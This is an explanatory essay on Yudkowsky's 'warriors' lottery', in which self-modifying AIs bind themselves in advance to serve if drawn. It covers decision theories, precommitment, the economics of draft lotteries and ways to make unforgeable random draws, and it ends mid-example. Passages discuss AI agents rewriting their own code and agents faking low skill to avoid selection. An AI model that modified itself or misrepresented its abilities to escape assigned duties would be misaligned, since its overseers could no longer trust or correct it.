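# Choosing by lot who bears a cost: self-modifying agents, precommitment and reflective consistency

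## The warriors' lottery and the ideas behind it

The warriors' lottery is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. A group comes under attack. Every member would rather the group fought than surrendered, but would also rather be a civilian than a soldier, so the group draws lots to decide who fights. An agent that willingly entered the lottery may find, once it has lost, that it would do better to run away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, described the case in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, an April 2009 post on the web forum LessWrong. His warriors are AIs that can edit their own code, so before the draw they can change what they will do after it, which people mostly cannot do.

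### The thought experiment

Yudkowsky was answering an argument that rational people lose wars. In it, barbarians who know nothing of probability theory attack a country of careful reasoners. The barbarians charge because they expect courage to be rewarded in the afterlife. Each reasoner sees no reward in dying, hopes that somebody else will fight, and stays at home. The civilians also hold back supplies, since one person's contribution will hardly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky conceded that if rational people were bound to lose in this way, he could not in good conscience recommend rationality to the public. But he denied that ideally rational agents would behave like this.

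He asked the reader to imagine a community of self-modifying AIs that, as above, collectively prefer fighting to surrender but individually prefer civilian life to fighting. They hold a lottery whose result no agent can predict. Before the draw, all of them rewrite their code, including the many who will turn out to be civilians. Under the new code, an agent that loses the draw reports and fights in whatever way serves the community best, even if that means walking calmly to its death.

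Yudkowsky did not explain why the draw has to be unpredictable, but the reason is simple: the bargain attracts everyone only while each agent might still draw either lot. An agent that knew it would be selected would be choosing between certain service and whatever it could get by staying out of the scheme, so the lottery would give it no reason to join. If an agent knew it would remain a civilian, it could adopt the new code without fear, but its promise to serve would help nobody because it would never be called on.

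The passage claims that self-modifying agents would bind themselves in advance, so the selected agent serves because its earlier self made sure it would. It also claims, in one bracketed sentence, that a reflectively consistent decision theory (roughly, one that its user has no reason to replace) produces the same behaviour without any self-modification. In that case, the agent serves because serving is rational even after it learns that it was selected. This second claim is much bolder, and the post hardly argues for it. Yudkowsky joked that the margins were too small to hold the conditions that his theory requires, and a commenter under the post remarked that he had yet to disclose the theory. He sketched it later that year in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* and wrote it up at length in 2010.

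### Before the draw and after it

In economists' terms, we can judge the lottery *ex ante* (before anyone knows the result) or *ex post* (afterwards). Suppose that a hundred agents need twenty warriors, that each warrior has a 30 percent chance of dying, and that every agent would have a 50 percent chance of dying if nobody served. Ex ante, the lottery lowers each agent's risk to 6 percent. Ex post, twenty agents face a 30 percent risk, and the other eighty are safe as long as the defence holds.

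A plan is dynamically inconsistent if it is best when the agent makes it but no longer best when a later step is due. For example, a person may prefer at eleven at night to get up at six, but when the alarm rings they prefer to sleep in and press the snooze button. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* connects this habit with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly over the first part of a delay and more slowly after that. A crude version divides the reward by one plus the number of days' delay. A hundred dollars today then counts as 100 and a hundred and fifty tomorrow as 75, so the person takes the hundred. Ten days earlier, the same two rewards counted as about 9.1 and 12.5, so the person would have chosen to wait.

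The idea goes back to Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. His consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a period and weights each future pleasure by how far off it is. Strotz proved that a consumer who is free to reconsider will, in general, keep to his original plan only if the weight on a pleasure *t* years away has the form *k^t*, so that every extra year of delay shrinks it by the same proportion. With any other weighting, he departs from the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. He becomes a spendthrift if he fails to notice this about himself. A consumer who does notice can settle for the best plan that he will actually carry out, or take steps to hold himself to the plan he prefers now. Strotz called the second course "the strategy of precommitment".

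The selected agent's plan fails in a similar way, but this time because the agent has learned the lottery's result. It is no less patient than it was the day before, and it values its life just as much. Before the draw, "serve if selected" was part of an arrangement that also gave the agent a good chance of being a protected civilian. Now the agent knows that only others will be protected.

### Two uses of precommitment

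A precommitment is an act that fixes what the agent will do later, whatever it would then prefer. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song and live, has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster made the scene the standard illustration in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses binds himself to guard against his own later wishes, but the economist Thomas Schelling had been more interested in commitments that influence other people. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he explained how a party can gain by visibly giving up its freedom to back down. For example, an army can burn the bridge behind it to show the enemy that it can no longer retreat.

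In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) illustrated the difference with a small game from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and can trust Column or play safe. Column then either exploits Row or holds back.

| | Column holds back | Column exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **Row trusts** | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
| **Row plays safe** | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

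Column does better by exploiting, whatever Row has done. Row can work this out and so plays safe, and both end up with 2, although both would have preferred the top left corner. Column would gladly give something up for a device that made exploitation impossible. The device is worth having because of what Row will do on learning of it, not because Column expects its own preferences to change, which they don't. If Row does not learn of it, Column holds back against a cautious opponent and gets 1, the worst possible result. A purely private resolution is therefore useless to Column, whereas it would have been enough for Ulysses, had he been able to keep one.

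The warriors' lottery requires both kinds of commitment. An agent has to make sure that it will bear the cost if it loses the draw, and it has to let the others know that it has done so, because they are deciding whether to bind themselves too.

Precommitment also uses resources, even if only a rope. McClennen distinguished the sophisticated chooser, who foresees the later temptation and gives something up to block it, from the resolute chooser, who keeps to the plan without precommitting and so avoids that loss. Yudkowsky thought it would be better still to choose by a method that gives the same answer when the plan is made and when it is carried out, so that no resolve is needed. That is the aim behind his bracketed sentence about the lottery.

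### Newcomb's problem

Yudkowsky derived his view of the lottery from his answer to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being called the Predictor, which is extremely good at predicting people, puts two boxes in front of an agent. Box A holds a thousand dollars. Box B holds a million dollars if the Predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The Predictor has already filled the boxes and left, so taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking box B alone, whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky nevertheless takes only box B. People who do so get a million dollars, while people who take both get a thousand.

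Four decision theories come up repeatedly in discussions of such cases. An agent that uses causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act it expects to have the best effects. It treats the contents of box B as already settled, so it takes both boxes. In timeless decision theory (TDT), Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should choose as though it were fixing the output of the computation it runs, wherever that computation occurs, including in a predictor's model of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put forward functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017 as a successor to TDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that function. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT), which Yudkowsky credited to Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai, picks the policy that is best by the beliefs it held before an observation, then follows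 it afterward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might face, such as "serve if selected, otherwise stay at home".

Yudkowsky moved from one-boxing to the lottery through two other cases. In the first, a candidate wins an election by 100,000 votes to 99,998. Any one of the winning voters could have stayed at home without changing the result, but he does not regard them as irrational. The second is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He holds that two AIs will cooperate in it if they use his kind of theory and know each other's source code. In each case, other agents or a model of the agent go through the same reasoning as the agent, so it would be a mistake for the agent to ask what its choice achieves while everything else stays fixed. He concluded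 that a society of such agents, with common knowledge of how they all reason, would avoid Nash equilibria (outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone) that leave everyone worse off than necessary. They would reach Pareto optima, in which no one can do better without someone else doing worse, so they would fight if they all agreed that fighting was better than surrender.

A defender of CDT need not accept any of this, but even a CDT agent will want to become an agent that takes one box if it considers Newcomb's problem early enough. If it rewrites its code before the Predictor looks, the rewrite will cause the Predictor to put a million dollars in box B. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the agent compares a million dollars with the new code to a thousand with the old, so by its own standards it should make the change. The first of his two claims about the lottery therefore does not require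 anyone to give up CDT.

### Reflective consistency

The CDT agent that wants to rewrite itself is reflectively inconsistent. Yudkowsky applies the term to any decision algorithm whose user wishes she had a different one. Dynamic inconsistency is a special case, since an agent that expects to abandon a good plan will wish its future self chose differently. He admitted that nobody had a general method for calculating how much better one algorithm is than another, so one can show the inconsistency only for particular problems, one at a time.

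Yudkowsky also saw that requiring reflective consistency in every case is too harsh. A superintelligence might threaten to kill an agent's daughter unless the agent picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. An agent that can rewrite itself to choose this way should do so quickly, but that doesn't make alphabetical order a rational way to choose. Yudkowsky therefore counts reflective inconsistency against a theory only where the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the reasoning behind the decision. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, in his view, because the Predictor rewards one-boxers however they arrived at their choice.

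There are two reasons to be careful with the second claim about the lottery. The first is that reflective consistency does not single out one theory. According to Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, UDT appears to have the property, and so, in a different way, does "son of CDT", the successor that a CDT agent would design for itself. If a CDT agent gets its first chance to rewrite itself after the draw, it will not design a successor that serves, because by then such a rewrite could only put it in danger. The UDT agent and this successor could therefore both be content with their theories, even though only the UDT agent would serve.

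The other reason comes from philosophers who see no fault in the inconsistency. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, considers the principle that a plan is rational to adopt exactly when it is rational to carry out at every step. Some versions of CDT violate this principle even when the agent's desires stay the same and its beliefs change only as they should. Schwarz does not think this obviously counts against them. An agent directly controls only what it does now, and for the purpose of deciding, its later acts are like somebody else's. On this view, the selected agent makes no mistake by running away, but the group made one earlier when it let the draw go ahead without binding anyone to the result.

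### Staying out and backing out

An agent in the lottery faces two temptations. Before the draw, it can decline to bind itself, let the others do so, and be protected by those who end up fighting. After the draw, if it has lost, it can refuse to go. The rewriting Yudkowsky described deals with the second temptation, because an agent with the new code no longer chooses by the preference that would have made it run. It does nothing about the first, because an agent that means to free-ride will leave its code alone. In the 2009 post all the AIs change their code, but the sentence doesn't explain why the last of them would. Yudkowsky's answer has to come from his wider claim about agents who share his decision theory and know that they share it. So even the first of his two claims depends on the second if the agents cannot make their commitments conditional on one another's.

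The rewriting also has to last. An agent that could edit itself before the draw can presumably edit itself again afterwards, so the new code must leave it with no wish to do so. Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies the general problem, called tiling, of whether the properties of an agent's design carry over to the versions of itself it creates.

Anyone who wanted to build such a scheme would have to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

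1. Is the lottery better for every agent, ex ante, than having nobody serve?
2. How can the group draw lots so that no agent can foresee the result or rig it?
3. What gets every agent to bind itself before the draw, when each would gain by leaving that to the others?
4. What does an agent have to change in itself so that it will serve if selected, and could an agent with the right decision theory serve without changing anything?
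5. When does a precommitment come too late, or hold an agent to something that it ought not to do?
6. What can take the place of rewriting when the agents are people?

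## Working out whether the lottery is worth joining

An agent deciding whether the lottery is better than surrender can start by comparing two chances of dying. Let *n* be the number of agents and *k* the number of warriors the group needs. Let *d* be the chance that a warrior dies, and *s* the chance that each agent dies if nobody serves. In a fair draw an agent becomes a warrior with probability *k/n*. If the defence is sure to hold, civilians run no risk, so the agent's overall chance of dying is (*k/n*) × *d*. The lottery beats surrender when

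(*k/n*) × *d* < *s*

The earlier illustration passed this test easily, because even a warrior was safer than a member of a group that surrendered. The running example from here on is a harder case in which the warrior faces the higher risk, with *n* = 100, *k* = 20, *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.3. Each agent's risk is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 under the lottery and 0.30 under surrender. If warriors are certain to die (*d* = 1), the lottery is still better, with a risk of 0.20 against 0.30. By the same inequality, the lottery is worth joining only if there are fewer than 60 warriors when *d* = 0.5, or fewer than 30 when *d* = 1.

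The test assumes that death is all that matters and that twenty warriors are enough. An agent that would hate living under the barbarians should count surrender as worse than 0.30. If the defence might fail even at full strength, the agent should also add its risk of dying as a civilian after a defeat. With an even chance of defeat, this added risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. The total risk of death under the lottery is then 0.22 when *d* = 0.5, so the lottery is still worth joining. When *d* = 1 the total is 0.32, and the group should surrender. An agent might do better by staying out while the others draw, but that is a separate problem from whether the lottery is better than no defence.

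### What the selected agent faces

An agent that has lost the draw has a 0.5 probability of dying if it serves. Suppose that each missing warrior adds 0.05 to the probability of defeat, and that a deserter shares the fate of the civilians. An agent that deserts alone then dies with probability 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, so serving is more than thirty times as dangerous.

Expecting the others to desert too makes no difference. If all twenty desert, defeat is certain and each faces a risk of 0.30, which is still better than 0.5. Deserting is therefore safer whatever the other nineteen do, and if every selected agent deserts, the whole group is back at the 0.30 it wanted to avoid. The figure of 0.10 applies only if the losers obey the lottery. An agent that expects all of them to desert should value the draw no more highly than surrender.

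### The bomber lottery

A story from the Second World War applies similar arithmetic to aircrews. The psychologist Steven Pinker retold it in *How the Mind Works* (1997), taking it from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who believed it but could not verify it. At a bomber base in the Pacific, a flier had a 25 percent chance of surviving his quota of missions. Somebody calculated that planes could carry twice as many bombs, and so do the job in half as many flights, if they left behind the fuel for the return trip. If the fliers drew lots, half would fly to certain death and half would stay on the ground, so each man's chance of survival would rise to 50 percent. Nobody carried out the plan. Pinker thought few of us would accept such an offer, because people will volunteer for a risk of death in a group only if they do not know when death will come.

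A commenter under *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* told the story as a real case of the warriors' lottery, but applied the 25 percent to a single bombing run. Another reader found that hard to believe, because most of the eighty men on the Doolittle raid of 1942 survived even though their planes did not carry enough fuel to return from Japan. The commenter then corrected the figure to cover the whole quota of missions. The other reader replied that the scheme no longer made sense, because a flier who normally flew several missions must have had a better than even chance of surviving each one, so one-way flights would have been a bad deal.

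The doubter was right. A one-way flight carries two normal loads of bombs and loses one crew, which is half a crew per load. A return flight carries one load and loses the crew with probability *q*. If every crew drops its bombs before it is lost, the one-way scheme saves lives only when *q* is above 0.5. If the quota is one flight, *q* is 0.75, so a hundred crews deliver a hundred loads and seventy-five of them die, whereas fifty one-way crews could have delivered the same bombs. If the quota is two flights, *q* is 0.5 and the two schemes lose the same number of crews per load. If the quota is ten, *q* is only about 13 percent, and a hundred crews deliver about 579 loads. Matching that would take 290 one-way crews, which the base does not have. The promised 50 percent is therefore correct only if the quota is one flight.

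The commenters also argued about repeated draws, since a flier who draws the long straw today may have to draw again tomorrow. At the original, implausible risk of 75 percent per mission, drawing lots still helps, because a flier survives two draws with probability 1/4 and two ordinary missions with probability 1/16. But if the missions never stop, everyone eventually dies under either system.

Repetition can also make the warriors' lottery not worth joining. Suppose that the barbarians return every year, that a fifth of the surviving agents must serve each time, and that a single surrender would end the attacks but carry a 0.30 risk of death. One draw carries a 0.10 risk of death, but by the fourth an agent's chance of having died is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. If service means certain death, that chance reaches 0.36 after two draws. In both cases the series is riskier than surrender, even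 though each draw on its own is safer. An agent that rewrites its code to obey the lottery therefore needs to know whether it has agreed to one draw or to all of them.

### Paying volunteers

A group could instead raise the pay for warriors until enough agents volunteer, so that nobody would have to obey a draw. One commenter on the 2009 post proposed an auction for this purpose, paid for by the agents who stay at home.

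The economist Ted Bergstrom showed in *Soldiers of Fortune* (1986), however, that a draft lottery is Pareto superior to a voluntary army when all the workers have the same wealth, abilities and preferences. Judged before the draw, the lottery makes some of them better off and none worse off. To recruit volunteers, the group has to make soldiers and civilians equally content, since identical people would otherwise all want the better job. With a lottery, the group can instead divide the money in whatever way gives each worker the best prospects.

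An example with invented numbers shows the gain. A hundred agents have 120 units of money each, and twenty of them must serve as soldiers. Every agent considers being a soldier on any income as good as being a civilian on half that income. Volunteers therefore need twice a civilian's income, so soldiers get 200 units and civilians get 100, which uses up all 12,000 units. Everyone is then as well off as a civilian with 100 units.

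In the lottery, the group draws lots for the jobs and everyone receives 120, whichever job they get. An agent has an 80 percent chance of being a civilian on 120 and a 20 percent chance of being a soldier on 120, which feels like civilian life on 60. The value of this gamble depends on the agent's attitude to risk. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to its satisfaction (logarithmic utility), the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed civilian income of about 104.5, and each agent is better off than under the voluntary system.

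Bergstrom's second result is that if being a civilian is a "normal good", something people want more of as they get richer, then the best pay schedule leaves people hoping not to be drawn. The example meets this condition. At volunteer pay, a soldier on 200 and a civilian on 100 are equally content. If each gets 10 more, the civilian has 110, but the soldier, on 210, is only as content as a civilian on 105. The extra money does more for the civilian, so the agents can improve their prospects by agreeing to pay soldiers less and civilians more. They should keep shifting pay until another unit of money adds the same satisfaction in either job, which here happens when both earn 120. At that point a soldier would much rather be a civilian. Raising soldiers' pay back to 200 would remove this regret, but it would give every agent worse prospects before the draw.

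The lottery helps because occupations are all-or-nothing. If everyone could do a fifth of a soldier's job, the group could divide the work. Since they can't, a lottery can give each agent a one-in-five chance of doing the whole job. Bergstrom thought standard general equilibrium theory, which studies all markets together, had a major flaw because it assumed that occupations could be divided.

### Gambling with money first

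Bergstrom also showed that people can achieve the same result as a lottery over occupations by gambling before they choose their occupations. In the example, the group first collects 18 from everyone to pay its soldiers, leaving each agent with 102. The agents then enter a fair draw with twenty losing tickets, which leaves each winner with 120 and each loser with 30. Finally, the army offers 90 to anyone who enlists.

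A loser can stay a civilian with 30, or enlist and have 120, which is worth only 60 to a soldier, so it enlists. A winner already has 120. Enlisting would give it 210, which is worth only 105 to a soldier, so it stays a civilian. The twenty losers fill the army and everyone has 120, exactly as under the draft lottery. But here the soldiers choose to serve because they have so little money left.

When this works, the agents do not have to bind themselves to serve, but they must hand over their stakes before the draw. Otherwise a loser will refuse to pay, and the group will need a way to enforce gambling debts. The pay must also be enough to keep a soldier at its post once the fighting starts. Suppose the army pays only those who stay to the end, and an agent cares about money only while it is alive. In the running example, a soldier that stays has a 50 percent chance of surviving to enjoy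 its pay, while one that runs has a 98.5 percent chance of surviving without it. The soldier will stay only if it finds life with the pay almost twice as good as life without it.

When *d* = 1, no wage is high enough, because the soldier will not survive to spend it. If the soldier has children and cares about them, the group could pay them instead. Otherwise the money gamble fails in the case Yudkowsky had in mind when he wrote of AIs marching calmly to their deaths, and the agents have to bind themselves in some other way.

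Paying the soldiers also requires a promise from the civilians. A commenter who expected the barbarians to kill him said he would rather owe a trillion dollars than fight, especially if every other civilian owed as much, because they could agree after the war that the debt was silly and cancel it. The commenter who had proposed the auction replied that this assumed nobody would really have to pay, and that good debt collectors would solve the problem. But if the civilians can cancel the debt, a soldier who gets paid after the war has little reason to enlist. Either some of the money has to be out of the civilians' reach before the fighting begins, or the civilians have to bind themselves to pay as firmly as the warriors would have bound themselves to fight.

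### Agents with a common goal

The problem changes if the agents do not put their own lives first. Another commenter pointed out that a society whose members all had the same utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much an agent wants them) would need neither a lottery nor a penalty for deserters. The most skilled would fight willingly, because they would see that it served everyone's shared goal. A participant in *Seq Rerun Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, a later discussion of the post, likewise took Yudkowsky's example to be about egoists, and argued that if they can cooperate in a war, it is no surprise that altruists can.

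In the running example, a lone deserter reduces its own chance of dying by 0.485, from 0.5 to 0.015. It also raises the risk to each of the eighty civilians by 0.015, which adds 1.2 expected deaths. An agent that counts every life equally will therefore serve without any binding. It would still serve if it valued another agent's life at a little over 40 percent of its own (0.485 / 1.2 ≈ 0.40). If service means certain death, the threshold rises to 82 percent. These figures assume that the other nineteen warriors hold their positions and that their risk does not change.

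Such agents might still draw lots if they were all equally skilled, because somebody has to go and it does not matter who. The draw would keep them from all volunteering at once or all waiting for one another, and no agent would have a reason to disobey the result.

### Agents that differ

Bergstrom's argument for the lottery depends on people being alike. If twenty of the hundred agents hardly mind soldiering, a small payment will recruit exactly those twenty. A lottery for twenty places would pick only four of them on average, along with sixteen agents who hate the work.

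Agents can also differ in how well they fight. One critic of the 2009 post called selection by lottery "a laughably bad heuristic", because an army of random individuals would lose to one of young, strong and healthy soldiers. He added that a lottery weighted toward the fittest would be no different from the military draft Yudkowsky had condemned in the same post. Yudkowsky agreed that the matter was more complex when agents have "different risk-bearing efficiencies". He suggested that if everyone knew the judge was fair, or could check the rules, they might all know they ran an equal risk, in the sense that any of them might be recruited as a teenager. But he wondered whether this was the same sort of equal risk for somebody with genes for combat effectiveness. He expected a rational society to work this out but did not say how.

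The test for joining extends to this case. If agent *i* serves with probability *pᵢ* and has its own risks *dᵢ* and *sᵢ*, it prefers the lottery to surrender when *pᵢ* × *dᵢ* is less than *sᵢ*. Suppose half of the hundred agents are skilled and die in service with probability 0.25, while the other half die with probability 0.75. Everyone's risk from surrender is still 0.30. The group still needs twenty warriors, and it could draw them in at least three ways.

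| Method | Chance of serving: skilled / unskilled | Chance of dying: skilled / unskilled | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of serving | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 10 |
| Equal chance of dying | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.075 / 0.075 | 7.5 |
| Draw only from the skilled | 0.40 / 0 | 0.10 / 0 | 5 |

Every agent prefers all three methods to surrender, so the test doesn't determine which one to use. Skilled agents like the equal draw best, while unskilled agents would rather leave the fighting to the skilled. If the agents could agree on a method before learning which kind they were, they would all choose to draw only from the skilled, because that gives each an overall risk of just 0.05. Yudkowsky may have meant this by his remark about teenagers and genes. But an AI that has always known its abilities was never in that position, and a skilled one may refuse to be bound by what it would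 have agreed to without that knowledge.

Equal chances can even be worse for everyone than unequal ones. In *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) give an example in which three people are assigned to three jobs without using money. The first two people value jobs A, B and C at 100, 10 and 0, while the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Giving everyone a one-third chance of each job yields expected values of about 36.7, 36.7 and 60. If the third person takes job B and the other two toss a coin for jobs A and C, the expected values rise to 50, 50 and 80.

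A could be civilian life, B a moderately dangerous job such as driving supplies, and C the front line. An agent that hardly minds driving should get that job outright, which gives the other two a better chance of staying at home. After an equal draw, no swap of jobs can make one agent better off without making another worse off, because all three rank the jobs in the same order. The waste is visible only ex ante, before the draw, when the agents can still trade their chances.

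Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed finding such improvements with a simulated market. People report how much they value each position, and the procedure uses these reports to buy them "probability shares" in the positions. The organisers can give some people more weight than others. When there are many people relative to the places in each position, people have good reason to report honestly. The procedure assumes that everyone will take up the position the final draw gives them, so it does nothing to stop the selected agent from running away.

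It is harder to get agents to be honest about their skill than about their preferences. Under the method that equalises the chance of dying, a skilled agent that passes for unskilled cuts its chance of serving from 0.30 to about 0.10, and its risk of death from 0.075 to about 0.025. Weighted draws therefore require a skill test that works even on agents trying to fail it.

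## Making a draw that nobody can foresee or rig

Even when all the agents are alike and have equal chances, some of them may try to learn the result early or to change it. The lottery in *Bayesians vs. Barbarians* is "unpredictable to any agent", but how unpredictable it has to be depends on the risks. Suppose that one refusal cancels the scheme, so that no agent can stay out and let the others protect it. An agent that expects to lose the draw with probability *q* then faces a risk of *q* × *d* if it joins and *s* if it refuses. It joins only if

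*q* × *d* < *s*

In the running example, *q* must be below 0.6. If warriors are certain to die, it must be below 0.3. A fair draw gives every agent a *q* of 0.2, which leaves some room for foreknowledge, but an agent that knows it will lose has a *q* of 1 and refuses in both cases. (If service were safer than surrender, even this agent would join, and secrecy would not matter.)

An unreliable leak can still do damage. Suppose a list of twenty names goes round before the draw. It is the real result with probability *p* and is otherwise unrelated to it. An agent on the list expects to serve with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.2, which is 0.6 when *p* is 0.5. When *d* = 1 the limit is 0.3, so the agents on the list will refuse if the list has more than one chance in eight of being real.

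### How the pool unravels

The group could let the forewarned agents go and draw its twenty warriors from the rest. Suppose *d* = 1 and every draw leaks. The twenty agents on the first list leave, since the worst they can then face is the 0.30 risk that comes with surrender. The other eighty draw again, each with a 20/80 (0.25) chance of serving, which is still better than surrender. That list leaks too, and another twenty leave. The remaining sixty would each face a 20/60 (0.33) risk, so they prefer to surrender.

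With *d* = 0.5 the pool lasts longer, because the risk is only 0.125 with eighty agents, 0.167 with sixty and 0.25 with forty. But if twenty more leave, the last twenty all have to serve, at a risk of 0.5 each, and they refuse too.

Early news can ruin insurance in the same way. Two farmers who know that a storm will destroy one of their fields, but not which, can agree to share the harvest from the surviving field. Once they know which field will be destroyed, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, analysed an economy in which people trade claims to goods under uncertainty. If somebody reveals what will happen before trading opens, people who hold the wrong claims can no longer exchange them for better ones. He concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until they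 had traded.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, although Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*, credits Jacques Drèze with identifying it first. Hatchondo cites a survey of relatives of people with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer. Of the relatives interviewed, 57 percent turned down a free genetic test, and one reason they gave was that they might lose their health insurance.

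Hirshleifer found that the announcement no longer hurts people once they have traded to the positions they want. Likewise, the group can safely publish the lottery result once every agent has bound itself. He also allowed that early news can be useful when people have something to produce, because they can change their plans in time. For example, warriors who learned of their selection months ahead could train. The group can get this benefit and keep the insurance if its agents bind themselves early and it holds the draw soon afterwards.

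### The draft lottery of 1969

On 1 December 1969, the US Selective Service System drew capsules from a bowl to decide the order in which it would call up men for the Vietnam War. Each of the 366 capsules held a date, and men born on the first date drawn would be called up first. This looks like an easy way to get an unpredictable result.

Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, described the preparations using a newspaper account that the officer in charge told him was basically correct. Officials put the January capsules in a wooden box, poured the February ones in beside them, and pushed the two groups together with a cardboard divider. They did the same with each later month, so the January capsules went through eleven rounds of mixing and the December capsules only one. An officer shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs. Shortly before the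 draw, officials brought it down and emptied it into a bowl two feet deep. Nobody stirred the capsules, and the people drawing them mostly took them from the top.

Men born late in the year received too many of the low numbers, which meant an early call-up. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, reported a correlation of −0.226 between a date's position in the year and its lottery number. He also used a simpler comparison, suggested by Fienberg, which showed that dates in the second half of the year received 109 of the 183 lowest numbers and dates in the first half received 74. A fair draw would produce a split this uneven less than once in two thousand tries. Officials changed the procedure for the next lottery, and the same test showed no evidence of bias.

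They could have learned from the draft lottery of 1940. According to Fienberg, officials that year poured 9,000 capsules into a bowl in batches of about a hundred and stirred them with a paddle that some witnesses thought too small. None of the first 2,400 numbers drawn was between 300 and 600.

The 1969 draw was unfair, but a bias of that size would not have stopped agents from joining the warriors' lottery. In the running example, it would raise the chance of serving from 0.20 to about 0.24 for half the agents and lower it to about 0.16 for the other half. Both are below the limits of 0.6 and 0.3, so every agent would still prefer the lottery to surrender, even if it knew of the bias in advance. A leak that lets a single agent learn whether it will serve is more dangerous.

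### Better sources of randomness

A computer program that generates random-looking numbers is a poor substitute for drawing lots from a bowl, since anyone who knows its starting value can run it and get the same numbers. A digit of pi would be no safer, because a fast enough agent could calculate it before the draw.

Quantum physics offers a better source of randomness. In a Bell test, physicists measure the two particles of a pair in separate places and, over many pairs, find correlations that no values fixed in advance could produce. *Experimentally Generated Random Numbers Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signaling* (Bierhorst et al., 2017) reports using such a test on photons to generate numbers. Nobody could predict them under any physical theory that rules out faster-than-light signals and lets experimenters choose their measurements independently.

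Somebody still has to read the equipment and report the results honestly. NIST, the US standards institute, and the University of Colorado Boulder have turned the experiment into a public service called CURBy. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (2024) explains how outsiders can check the processing of the raw data, using linked records that several parties keep. According to the version published in *Nature*, the service completed 7,434 of 7,454 attempts in its first 40 days, and each success produced 512 random bits. Picking twenty warriors from a hundred agents takes about 69 bits, since there are roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible groups.

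### Trusted drawers and public beacons

The agents could ask a third party to make the draw. In a simple version from Harvey Mudd College's *CS181A Notes #7 Miscellaneous Protocols*, two people each send a 0 or a 1 to the third party, who announces 0 if the numbers match and 1 if they differ. But the third party could lie about the result or warn a friend.

A group can reduce this risk by leaving the organiser of the draw almost nothing to decide. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, chooses the voting members of its nominations committee from a pool of volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a way to do this that anyone can check. The organiser publishes the list of volunteers early enough for people to dispute who belongs on it, along with the exact formula and the future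 source of the random numbers. An earlier draft, *Verifiable Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2001), gives government-run lotteries as an example of such a source. Once the winning numbers are out, anyone can apply the formula and get the same names.

A public randomness beacon is faster because it publishes a new number on a fixed schedule. The drand beacon, run by a group called the League of Entropy, publishes one every three seconds. Many computers produce each number jointly, so nobody can predict it unless the operators of a set minimum number of them collude. The agents can use the number to shuffle a list of their names by a rule they have all agreed on, then take the first twenty.

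*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses drand for audits in which an owner has to show a random sample of a private dataset. The owner first registers a digital fingerprint of every item with several independent servers, and a later drand number picks the sample. The servers are meant to stop the owner from backdating the registration or secretly making several draws and showing only the best. In one example, the audit samples 100 items from a dataset of 1,000 that contains ten bad ones. The owner's probability of escaping detection is 0.35 with one draw and rises to 0.88 with five secret draws.

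Secret redraws would be even more useful to an organiser in the warriors' lottery. An organiser that was also in the pool and could draw three times and keep the best result would serve only if it lost all three draws, which cuts its chance of serving from 0.2 to 0.008. The group must therefore agree in advance on one list, one formula and which beacon number to use, and be wary of any excuse for starting again. Karamuk and colleagues do not allow a retry after a draw that could still count. They treat the audit as failed instead, even if a server really has broken down.

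### Drawing together by commit and reveal

Agents that trust no outsider can make the draw themselves. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. Alice picks a whole number and sends Bob a scrambled version of it. Bob guesses whether the number is odd or even. Alice then reveals the number, and Bob scrambles it himself to check that she has not changed it. The scrambling requires a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but too hard to reverse. In Blum's full protocol, Alice could cheat only by finding the prime factors of a 160-digit number, which he assumed would take a thousand of the best computers of the time more than five years. Agents with better hardware would need a longer number.

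The method extends to any number of participants. In *RANDGENER* (2023), everyone publishes a commitment to a random value, everyone then reveals their value, and a formula combines the values. Suppose agents A, B and C need one warrior. Each picks 0, 1 or 2 at random, and they agree to add the numbers and divide by three. A remainder of 0 selects A, 1 selects B, and 2 selects C.

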